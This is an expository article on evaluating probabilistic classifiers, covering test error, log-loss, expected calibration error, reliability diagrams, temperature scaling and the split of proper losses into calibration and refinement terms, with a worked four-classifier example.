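# Expected calibration error, test error and log-loss as measures of a classifier's uncertainty

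## The four measures and how each is computed

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. A probabilistic classifier gives each possible class a probability instead of only naming one class. These probabilities matter to people who act on the predictions. A doctor may treat a tumour probability of 0.55 quite differently from one of 0.99, although the classifier would name the same class in both cases. The probabilities can't be checked directly, because test data contain the outcomes but not how probable they were.

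Most assessments of a classifier's uncertainty use four measures. The 0/1 test error counts wrong decisions. Log-loss scores the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Calibration at a given level compares one predicted probability with how often the event occurs among predictions at that probability, and the expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gap over all predictions. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) presents all four for problems with two classes.

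Weather forecasters were studying calibration long before neural networks existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide and gave the share of forecasts in each band that were followed by rain. The US National Weather Service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that forecasters could produce well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable".

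The single-number summary, the ECE, came much later. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it for two-class problems in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) and used it again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which most later authors cite for it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied a slightly different version to deep networks with many classes in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and their version became the usual one in machine learning.

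### Decisions and the 0/1 test error

Take $n$ test cases with true classes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, each one of $K$ possible classes. On case $i$ the classifier gives class $k$ the probability $p_i(k)$, and the $K$ probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is that highest probability:

$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_k\, p_i(k),\qquad \hat p_i=\max_k\, p_i(k).$$

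Confidence can never fall below $1/K$, so with two classes it runs from one half to 1.

The 0/1 test error is the share of test cases whose predicted class is wrong:

$$\text{Err}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(\hat y_i\neq y_i).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus the error. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) treats the error rate as an average penalty, with 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one, which makes explicit the assumption that all mistakes are equally bad.

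Test error depends on the probabilities only through which class has the highest one. With two classes, a classifier that raises its probability for the positive class from 0.51 to 0.99 on every case it already calls positive keeps the same test error. When the output is exactly one half, neither class has the higher probability, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, count the case as half an error.

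### Log-loss

Log-loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{LL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i(y_i).$$

Log-loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. Some authors, including Guo and colleagues, write the sum without dividing by $n$, which changes the scale but not the ranking of classifiers on the same test set. With two classes, a single case contributes $-y\ln f-(1-y)\ln(1-f)$, where $y$ is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, and $f$ is the probability of the positive class.

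The log-loss for a single case is 0 if the true class received probability 1, 0.105 if it received 0.9, 0.693 if it received 0.5, and 4.605 if it received 0.01. Silva Filho and colleagues note that a single case whose true class received probability 0 makes the average infinite, however good the other predictions are.

The formula uses only the probability given to the class that occurred, so on a case of class 1, the outputs (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both score $-\ln 0.8=0.223$. Their average losses over many cases can still differ. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), an example from the same survey. The expected loss is then $-(0.8\ln p(1)+0.2\ln p(2))$, which is 0.500 for the first output and 0.639 for the second, because class 2 occurs a fifth of the time and the second output gave it a probability of only 0.1. Log-loss is a proper loss, meaning that its expected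 value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probabilities.

### Calibration at a level

For calibration it is easiest to begin with two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class on input $x$, and let $f_\star(x)$ be the true probability. Fix a level $\ell$, say 0.7, and collect all the inputs on which the classifier outputs exactly that number. Clarté and colleagues define the calibration at level $\ell$ as the level minus the true frequency among those inputs:

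$$\Delta_\ell=\ell-\mathbb E\left[f_\star(x)\mid f(x)=\ell\right].$$

If it rains after 60 percent of the forecasts of 0.7, then the gap at 0.7 is $\Delta_{0.7}=0.7-0.6=0.1$. A classifier is perfectly calibrated when the gap is zero for every probability it outputs.

The second term is an average over a group of days whose true probabilities may differ. A forecaster who gives a 0.7 chance of rain every day is calibrated at that level even if the true chance was 0.5 on half the days and 0.9 on the other half. Judging calibration also takes many days with the same forecast, because rain on a single day with a forecast of 0.2 doesn't show that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

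That true frequency is called the calibrated score, written $C$. It is the true class probability given only the classifier's prediction, so with two classes $C=\mathbb P(Y=1\mid f(X))$ and the gap is $f(X)-C$. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that $C$ is never observed in practice, so it has to be estimated from outcomes.

### Reliability diagrams, overconfidence and underconfidence

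A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency on the vertical axis against the stated probability on the horizontal axis. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. The diagram is easy to draw when forecasters round their probabilities to tenths, because many forecasts then share the same value. Most classifiers output probabilities that almost never repeat, so people usually divide the probability scale into intervals, called bins, and plot one point for each bin.

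A reliability diagram can mislead in two ways. First, a point can be plotted at the wrong place along the horizontal axis. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of two perfect predictions, 0 for a negative case and 1 for a positive one. If the points are plotted at the centres of two wide bins, at 0.25 and 0.75, each is 0.25 away from the diagonal despite the perfect predictions. Plotting each point at the mean prediction in its bin removes the problem. Second, as Guo and colleagues warn, the points do not show how many cases each represents, so many authors also print a histogram of the predictions.

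A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. In a diagram that plots accuracy against confidence, overconfidence puts the points below the diagonal. In a diagram that plots the frequency of the positive class against its predicted probability, overconfidence puts the points above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because the probabilities are too extreme at both ends. On the left, for example, the classifier might output 0.05 for an event that happens 20 percent of the time. Underconfidence produces the reverse pattern, because the predictions are too close to the middle.

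Papers use "overconfident" in different ways, so a reader has to check a plot's axes. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) compares a neural network with a simpler method that adds up hourly rain amounts as if the hours were independent. It describes the simpler method as overconfident because its curve runs below the diagonal over most of the range, meaning that the method gave heavy rain too high a probability. But if the method forecasts a probability of 0.2 for heavy rain that occurs 10 percent of the time, the predicted class is "no heavy rain", and the method is underconfident in that class because it gives a probability of 0.8 to something that happens 90 percent of the time.

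### The expected calibration error and its binned estimate

The ECE turns the whole diagram into one number. It is the average absolute size of the gap over the predictions that the classifier makes:

$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb E_x\left[\,|\Delta_{f(x)}|\,\right]=\mathbb E\left[\,|f(X)-C|\,\right].$$

ECE gives more weight to levels that the classifier outputs more often. Because it uses the absolute value of each gap, a gap of 0.1 upwards at one level and a gap of 0.1 downwards at another do not cancel. ECE therefore does not show the direction of the gaps, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that a nonzero ECE can be a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

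This is the population ECE, a property of the classifier and of the world that supplies its cases. What papers report is nearly always a binned ECE computed from test data. In the version of Guo and colleagues, the analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and puts each test case into a bin $B_m$ according to its confidence. Let $n_m$ be the number of cases in bin $B_m$, and $r_m$ the number of those that the classifier gets right. Each bin then has an accuracy $a_m$ and a mean confidence $c_m$:

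$$a_m=\frac{r_m}{n_m},\qquad c_m=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in B_m}\hat p_i.$$

The estimate is the average gap between them, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m-c_m|.$$

Hallenbeck's rain table has enough data to compute a binned ECE, with the frequency of rain in place of accuracy. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, a frequency of 0.53. Taking each forecast as the midpoint of its band gives a gap of 0.08, which adds about 0.01 to the total when weighted by 15/123. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts in the twenties, a frequency of 0.23 and a gap of only 0.02. Summing over all the bands gives a binned ECE of about 0.05, so the 1920 forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, mostly by being too low.

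Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used ten bins to compute expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues used fifteen, and *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) still defines the measure with fifteen equal bins. Some analysts instead put the same number of cases into every bin, and *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. The calculated error depends on these choices, and Berta and colleagues note that the binned estimate tends to be too high.

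### Two conventions for two classes

With two classes, the name ECE refers to two measures that bin different quantities. The first bins the predicted probability of the positive class. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues defined ECE this way, comparing the mean prediction in each bin with the fraction of positive cases, and Clarté and colleagues follow them. The second, used by Guo and colleagues, bins the confidence in the predicted class and compares it with accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues trace this idea to 1977 work by Lichtenstein and others, who called it the half-range method because it uses only the half of the scale from 0.5 upwards.

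ECE computed from the positive-class probability can differ from ECE computed from confidence, the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 on 100 cases, of which 80 are positive, and 0.1 on another 100 cases, none of which is positive. For the positive class, the gaps are $0.9-0.8=0.1$ and $0.1-0=0.1$, so the ECE is 0.1. When confidence is used instead, all 200 predictions have confidence 0.9. The classifier is right on 80 of the first 100 cases and all of the second 100, so its accuracy is $180/200=0.9$ and the ECE is zero. This happens because the two groups are merged, and overconfidence in the positive predictions cancels underconfidence in the negative ones.

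The confidence version averages two signed gaps before taking the absolute value, so the gaps can cancel. For a two-class problem with exact frequencies, it is therefore never larger than the positive-class version. With more classes, it can be larger. In a toy example with thirty cases and three classes from the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues, the binned ECE is 0.187 with class 1 as the positive class and 0.212 for the confidence version.

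### Four classifiers on the same thousand cases

An example that can be checked by hand shows how much the measures can differ. It has 1,000 test cases, 500 positive and 500 negative.

Classifier A has confidence 0.9 on 500 of the cases and gets 450 of them right. On the other 500 it has confidence 0.7 and gets 350 right. Classifier B makes the same decisions as A but outputs 0.99 where A outputs 0.9, and 0.95 where A outputs 0.7. Classifier C also makes the same decisions as A, always with confidence 0.8. Classifier D always outputs 0.5 for both classes. We assume that each half of the cases contains as many positive as negative predictions, with errors equally common among both, so that the two conventions agree.

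A, B and C are wrong on the same 50 + 150 = 200 cases, so their test error is 20 percent. D has a tie between the classes on every case. Its test error is 50 percent if each tie counts as half an error. Any fixed rule for breaking ties also gives 50 percent, because the classes are balanced.

The calibration gaps follow directly. A is right on 450/500 = 0.9 of the cases where its confidence is 0.9, and on 350/500 = 0.7 where it is 0.7, so both gaps are zero and so is the ECE. B has gaps of $0.99-0.90=0.09$ and $0.95-0.70=0.25$, each on half of the cases:

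$$\text{ECE}_B=0.5\times0.09+0.5\times0.25=0.17.$$

C assigns all 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 800 of them, so its ECE is zero. D gives the positive class a probability of 0.5 in every case, and half the cases are positive, so its ECE is also zero. Using ten equal bins would leave all four ECE values unchanged. B's two confidence levels would fall into the top bin, with mean confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.80, but its ECE would still be 0.17 because confidence exceeds accuracy at both levels.

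For log-loss, each half of the cases contributes its accuracy times the loss on a right answer, plus its error rate times the loss on a wrong answer. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 means the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.1.

$$\text{LL}_A=\tfrac12\,(-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1)+\tfrac12\,(-0.7\ln0.7-0.3\ln0.3)=\tfrac12(0.325+0.611)=0.468$$

$$\text{LL}_B=\tfrac12\,(-0.9\ln0.99-0.1\ln0.01)+\tfrac12\,(-0.7\ln0.95-0.3\ln0.05)=\tfrac12(0.470+0.935)=0.702$$

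$$\text{LL}_C=-0.8\ln0.8-0.2\ln0.2=0.500,\qquad \text{LL}_D=-\ln0.5=0.693$$

| Classifier | Confidence on each half | Hit rate on each half | Test error | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 20% | 0 | 0.468 |
| B | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.702 |
| C | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 20% | 0 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

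B is right on 80 percent of the cases, yet its log-loss is worse than the coin-tosser's. Fifty of its 200 mistakes add 4.605 each to its total loss, and the other 150 add 2.996 each. Together the mistakes make up 97 percent of the total, and the 800 right answers make up the rest. B's high log-loss would not matter to someone who needed only the named class, but someone who bet on its stated odds would have been better off with D.

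A, B and C have the same test error, and A, C and D have the same ECE. C is a little artificial, but predictors like it are known to do well on calibration scores. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) cites a finding that a trivial predictor which always outputs the mean confidence can beat serious recalibration methods on the standard metrics. Log-loss differs between A and C because A's probabilities also show which half of the cases is safer.

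A trained classifier can be highly accurate but poorly calibrated because it is underconfident. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used simulated data to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It classified 99 percent of the test cases correctly but had an ECE of 0.14. If its decisions switch at a predicted probability of one half, nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence, because a classifier with so few mistakes has little room for its confidence to exceed its accuracy.

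### Temperature scaling

Recalibration suits a classifier like B, because its decisions are fine and only its probabilities are off. It adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities with a function fitted on held-out data, meaning data not used in training. The simplest form for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017.

A network with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$ first:

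$$p_T(k)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Setting $T=1$ leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. A larger $T$ moves them all towards $1/K$, and a $T$ close to zero moves the largest towards 1. The analyst chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log-loss on the held-out data and doesn't change the rest of the network.

The predicted class stays the same whatever the value of $T$. To see why, divide the probability of class $k$ by that of class $j$. The denominators cancel, and what remains is

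$$\frac{p_T(k)}{p_T(j)}=e^{(z_k-z_j)/T}.$$

Since $T$ is positive, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when $z_k>z_j$, so the class with the highest raw score has the highest probability at every temperature. Changing $T$ therefore leaves test error the same, but it can change confidence, log-loss and ECE.

Dividing classifier B's raw scores by a single number, $T$, makes it much better calibrated. With two classes, the difference between the raw scores is the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.60 at a confidence of 0.99 and 2.94 at 0.95. Dividing by $T=2.5$, which is close to the best value if the held-out cases behave like the test cases, gives 1.84 and 1.18, or confidences of 0.86 and 0.76. B's log-loss falls from 0.702 to 0.477, just above A's 0.468, and its ECE falls from 0.17 to 0.05.

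It does not reach zero, because the two halves need different corrections. Bringing 0.99 down to 0.90 takes a temperature of about 2.1, and bringing 0.95 down to 0.70 takes about 3.5. The single $T$ falls between these values, so the rescaled B is slightly underconfident on the easier half and still somewhat overconfident on the harder one. The rescaled B also makes the same 200 mistakes as before.

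## How log-loss combines calibration with the ability to tell classes apart

Of the measures in the worked example, only log-loss gave the four classifiers four different scores. It also ranked classifier B, which is right on 80 percent of the cases, below a coin-tosser. Both results follow because expected log-loss is exactly the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. Every proper loss can be split the same way.

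### Proper losses

Suppose an event has true probability $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than $p=q$, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) describes early work on such losses as the design of reward systems for human experts. An expert's stated probability should not depend on how the employer pays for it, and a proper loss guarantees that.

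Some natural-looking losses are not strictly proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the event has probability 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$, while a report of 1 receives only 0.3. An expert therefore does best by rounding every probability to 0 or 1. The 0/1 error is proper but not strictly proper, because any report on the correct side of one half does equally well.

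Log-loss is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. With true class probabilities $q(k)$, the expected log-loss of reporting $p$ exceeds that of reporting $q$ by

$$-\sum_k q(k)\ln p(k)+\sum_k q(k)\ln q(k)=\sum_k q(k)\ln\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$. Since $\ln x\le x-1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x=1$,

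$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\sum_k q(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}\ \ge\ -\sum_k q(k)\left(\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}-1\right)=\sum_k q(k)-\sum_k p(k)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Both sums are over the classes with $q(k)>0$, so the first equals 1 and the second is at most 1. The excess is zero only when $p(k)=q(k)$ for every class $k$.

### Splitting the loss in two

A classifier doesn't report on one event with a known probability, but the same algebra applies once its cases are grouped by prediction. Take all the inputs on which the classifier outputs a particular set of probabilities $p$. Among them, class $k$ occurs with some frequency $c(k)$, which is the value of the calibrated score for that prediction. The expected log-loss within the group is $-\sum_k c(k)\ln p(k)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k c(k)\ln c(k)$ gives

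$$-\sum_k c(k)\ln p(k)=\underbrace{\sum_k c(k)\ln\frac{c(k)}{p(k)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)}\;+\;\underbrace{\left(-\sum_k c(k)\ln c(k)\right)}_{H(c)}.$$

The second term, $H(c)$, is the entropy of the frequencies. It is zero when every case in the group belongs to the same class and largest when all classes are equally common. Averaging over all the groups gives the decomposition:

$$\mathbb E[\text{log-loss}]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[H(C)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

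The calibration error is zero when the predicted probabilities match the class frequencies. The refinement error depends only on how well the predictions sort the cases into groups with different class frequencies. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.99 doesn't change the groups, so it changes only the calibration error.

Meteorologists found this split long before machine learning researchers used it. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) credit Sanders with a two-part version in 1963 and Murphy with a three-part version in 1973. Both versions apply to the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes. In 1982, DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar split for every proper score with two classes. Bröcker extended it to any finite number of classes.

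The three-part version splits the refinement error again. Let $\bar c$ be the overall class frequencies, which forecasters call the climatology. Then

$$\mathbb E[H(C)]=H(\bar c)-\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,\bar c)\right].$$

The first part is the uncertainty of the problem, which is the same for every classifier. The second part, the resolution, measures how far the group frequencies spread around the overall frequencies. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) note in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* that, for log-loss, the resolution equals the mutual information between prediction and class, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning the prediction.

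### The four classifiers again

Classifier B's confidences of 0.99 and 0.95 go with hit rates of 0.90 and 0.70, so its calibration error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(0.9\,\|\,0.99)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(0.7\,\|\,0.95)=\tfrac12(0.144+0.324)=0.234.$$

Here each number stands for a two-class distribution. A has no calibration error, so its log-loss of 0.468 is all refinement error. B separates the easier half of the cases from the harder half exactly as A does, so it has the same refinement error. Adding B's calibration error gives its log-loss of 0.702.

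Classifier C, which always has a confidence of 0.8, also has no calibration error. Its log-loss of 0.500 is the entropy of a 0.8 to 0.2 split. This is 0.032 higher than A's log-loss, and the whole difference is refinement error, which arises because C gives the same confidence to cases that A separates.

The three-part version also explains why B does worse than the coin-tosser. The classes are balanced, so the uncertainty is $\ln2=0.693$, which is the coin-tosser's score. B's probabilities contain information about the classes, and this resolution lowers its log-loss by 0.225. But taking those probabilities literally adds a calibration error of 0.234, which slightly outweighs the reduction.

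One forecaster is "sufficient" for another if someone could imitate the second's forecasts by applying a function to the first's or adding random noise to them. A is sufficient for classifier C, because replacing A's 0.9 and 0.7 with 0.8 gives classifier C's output. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster's resolution is at least as high as the other's under every proper score. Its total score can still be worse if it is miscalibrated. For example, B is sufficient for D, because D's constant output can be imitated without any information, yet B has the higher log-loss.

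### Calibration error as avoidable loss

The calibration error also has a practical meaning. Suppose an analyst may replace each prediction $p$ by another, $g(p)$, using any function $g$ but no new information about the inputs. All the cases in a group still share one prediction, and since log-loss is proper, the best value for that group is its own class frequencies $c$. The best $g$ therefore maps every prediction to its calibrated score, and the loss that remains is the average entropy of $C$, the refinement error. Subtracting it from the original loss leaves

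$$\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\right]=\mathbb E[\text{log-loss of }f]-\min_g\,\mathbb E[\text{log-loss of }g\circ f].$$

Berta and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that, for all proper losses, calibration error is the loss that the best recalibration would remove. This variational identity underlies newer estimators of calibration error and the paper's rule for when to stop training a network. It also means that the improvement from any particular recalibration is a lower bound on calibration error, provided that the losses before and after it are population averages. For classifier B, temperature scaling lowered the log-loss by 0.225, which is 96 percent of the calibration error, and a single temperature cannot remove the remaining 0.009.

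Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, had already proved the case where the calibration error is zero. They showed that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs lowers a strictly proper loss. A version of the identity also holds without any assumption about where the cases come from. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, study a forecaster who predicts a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes chosen by an adversary. They show that the sum of the KL divergences between the observed frequencies and the forecasts equals the log-loss the forecaster could have avoided, in hindsight, by consistently replacing each forecast value with another.

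Training on log-loss does not guarantee zero calibration error, because the family of models may not contain the recalibrated classifier. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with one input $x$ and two equally common classes. Positive cases are spread evenly from −1 to 3, and negative cases from −3 to 1. The true probability of the positive class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps.

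The best such curve, found numerically, has a log-loss of about 0.424. Half the cases lie in the overlap, where no classifier can do better than chance, so the refinement error is $0.5\times0.693=0.347$. The rest, just under 0.08, is calibration error. A constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the same data but has a log-loss of 0.693. Minimising log-loss favours the curve over the calibrated constant because the curve reduces refinement error by more than four times as much as it increases calibration error.

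### ECE is not the calibration term

ECE and the calibration term of log-loss are both zero for a perfectly calibrated two-class classifier, but they measure the gap between prediction and frequency differently. ECE averages the absolute distance $|f-C|$, while log-loss uses the KL divergence. Berta and colleagues prove in *V-ECE* that no fixed proper loss has the absolute distance as its calibration term.

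The reason is geometric. With two classes, draw the expected loss of an honest forecaster as a curve over the true probability, from 0 to 1. For log-loss this is the entropy, an arch with its top at 0.693. Now fix a report $f$ and let the true probability $c$ vary. The expected loss of that report, $-c\ln f-(1-c)\ln(1-f)$, is a straight line in $c$, and it touches the arch at $c=f$. The vertical distance between line and arch is the divergence. Where the arch is smooth, the line is its tangent and the distance shrinks with the square of the gap:

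$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,f)\approx\frac{(c-f)^2}{2f(1-f)}\qquad\text{for small gaps}.$$

An absolute distance shrinks in proportion to the gap, so the arch would need a kink at every $f$ to produce one. This is impossible because a concave curve is smooth almost everywhere.

Small gaps therefore raise ECE much more than log-loss. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.02 adds 0.02 to ECE and about 0.0008 to log-loss. Halving the gap halves the increase in ECE and quarters the increase in log-loss.

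### What log-loss implies about ECE

The two quantities still constrain each other in one direction. Pinsker's inequality, for two classes, states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,f)\ \ge\ 2(c-f)^2.$$

To prove the inequality, hold $c$ fixed. Differentiating the left side minus the right side with respect to $f$ gives $(f-c)\left(\frac{1}{f(1-f)}-4\right)$. Since $f(1-f)$ is at most $1/4$, the second factor is never negative, so the difference falls until $f$ reaches $c$, where it is zero, and then rises. Luo and colleagues use a looser form, without the factor 2, to show that KL calibration is a stronger requirement than squared calibration error.

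An average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square, so

$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb E|f(X)-C|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E\left[(f(X)-C)^2\right]}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\right]}.$$

For classifier B the bound is $\sqrt{0.234/2}=0.34$, twice its actual ECE of 0.17. The bound is most useful when the log-loss is small. The calibration error never exceeds the whole log-loss, so an expected log-loss of 0.02 guarantees an ECE of at most 0.1.

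The KL calibration error can be arbitrarily large even when the ECE is small. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the positive class a probability of one in a million, and 1 percent of the cases are positive. Its ECE is just under 0.01, and its KL calibration error is 0.08. Lowering the prediction to $10^{-100}$ hardly changes the ECE but raises the KL calibration error to 2.25, and a prediction of exactly zero makes the KL calibration error infinite. However, if every prediction lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the KL calibration error is at most $\text{ECE}/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$, which for $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about a hundred times the ECE.

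With three or more classes, ECE can also miss calibration error that log-loss includes, because the usual version of ECE checks only the confidence, while the KL term compares all the probabilities. If a classifier always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), its confidence of 0.6 is correct and its ECE is zero, but its KL calibration error is $0.2\ln3=0.22$. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove how large the calibration error that ECE misses can be. For any classifier able to output every possible set of probabilities over $K$ classes, they construct a data distribution for which its ECE is zero but its Euclidean calibration error, the root mean square distance between $f(X)$ and $C$, is at least $\sqrt{0.99-1/K}$. With ten classes that is 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.41. The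 Pinsker bound on ECE still holds, because the KL divergence over all the probabilities also limits the error in any one of them.

### Accuracy, mean confidence and the two measures

Many evaluations report a classifier's accuracy next to its mean confidence. The difference between the two can never exceed the ECE. Write $a(\hat p)$ for the accuracy among predictions with confidence $\hat p$. Then

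$$|\text{accuracy}-\text{mean confidence}|=\left|\mathbb E[a(\hat p)-\hat p]\right|\ \le\ \mathbb E\,|a(\hat p)-\hat p|=\text{ECE}.$$

The same argument works for the binned estimate with any choice of bins, because the bins' signed gaps, weighted by bin size, add up to the overall difference. The estimate equals that difference when there is only one bin. With two classes, the bound also holds for the positive-class version of ECE, because that version is never smaller.

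Classifier B attains the bound because it is overconfident everywhere. When the gaps have opposite signs, they cancel in the difference between mean confidence and accuracy but not in the ECE. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.9 on half of the cases and 0.7 on the other half, and is right 80% of the time on each half. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.1. A classifier can therefore be miscalibrated even when its mean confidence equals its accuracy, and it must be miscalibrated when the two differ.

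Log-loss also limits the test error. When the predicted class is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the case costs at least $\ln2$. Hence

$$\text{Err}\ \le\ \frac{\text{log-loss}}{\ln 2},$$

and a log-loss of 0.1 rules out a test error above 14.4 percent. The bound is loose for ordinary classifiers. A's log-loss of 0.468 guarantees only that its error is below 68 percent, when in fact it is 20. A low test error gives no upper limit on log-loss, for the same reason that a low ECE gives none.

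### Why ECE is not a proper loss

A proper loss scores each prediction against its outcome, and a classifier's score is the average over its cases. ECE cannot be calculated case by case, because it compares each predicted probability with how often the event occurred across all the cases given that prediction.

Minimising ECE does not necessarily lead to the true probabilities. They have an ECE of zero, but so do many worse predictions. Bröcker points out that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, though hardly an informative one. In the example with the overlapping intervals, the less informative predictor even has the lower ECE. The constant prediction of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but is wrong half the time, while the logistic curve has an ECE of about 0.12 and a test error of 25 percent.

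Estimating ECE from data can make the incentive worse. If positive-class predictions are binned so narrowly that each bin holds a single case, the gap in each bin is the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). The binned ECE then becomes the improper loss under which an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 1.

### The Brier score and the problem of infinite loss

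The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed another strictly proper loss in 1950. With two classes, the Brier score is the average of $(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. With more classes it adds up the squared differences over all of them, which for two classes doubles the value. If the true probability is $q$, the expected two-class score of a report $f$ is

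$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=(f-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $f=q$, and replacing $q$ by the calibrated score $C$ gives the sum of a calibration term, the mean squared gap $\mathbb E[(f(X)-C)^2]$, and a refinement term, $\mathbb E[C(1-C)]$. Because no gap exceeds 1, the calibration term lies between $\text{ECE}^2$ and $\text{ECE}$. A small ECE therefore guarantees a small calibration term for the two-class Brier score, but not for log-loss.

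| Classifier | Log-loss: calibration | Log-loss: refinement | Log-loss: total | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement | Brier: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.234 | 0.468 | 0.702 | 0.035 | 0.150 | 0.185 |
| C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| D | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

B is clearly better than D, the coin-tosser, by the Brier score but slightly worse by log-loss. Both losses are strictly proper, so the same probabilities are ideal under each, but they can still rank classifiers that fall short of the ideal differently.

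The Brier score's practical advantage over log-loss is that it is always finite. Two classifiers that each give probability zero to the true class of one test case both have an infinite log-loss, even if one is far better on all the other cases. Analysts usually avoid this by raising very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, but the choice of minimum then affects the result. In a test set of 100 cases, one such case adds 0.35 to the log-loss if the minimum is $10^{-15}$ and 0.16 if it is $10^{-7}$. The same case adds at most 0.01 to the two-class Brier score, which needs no minimum.

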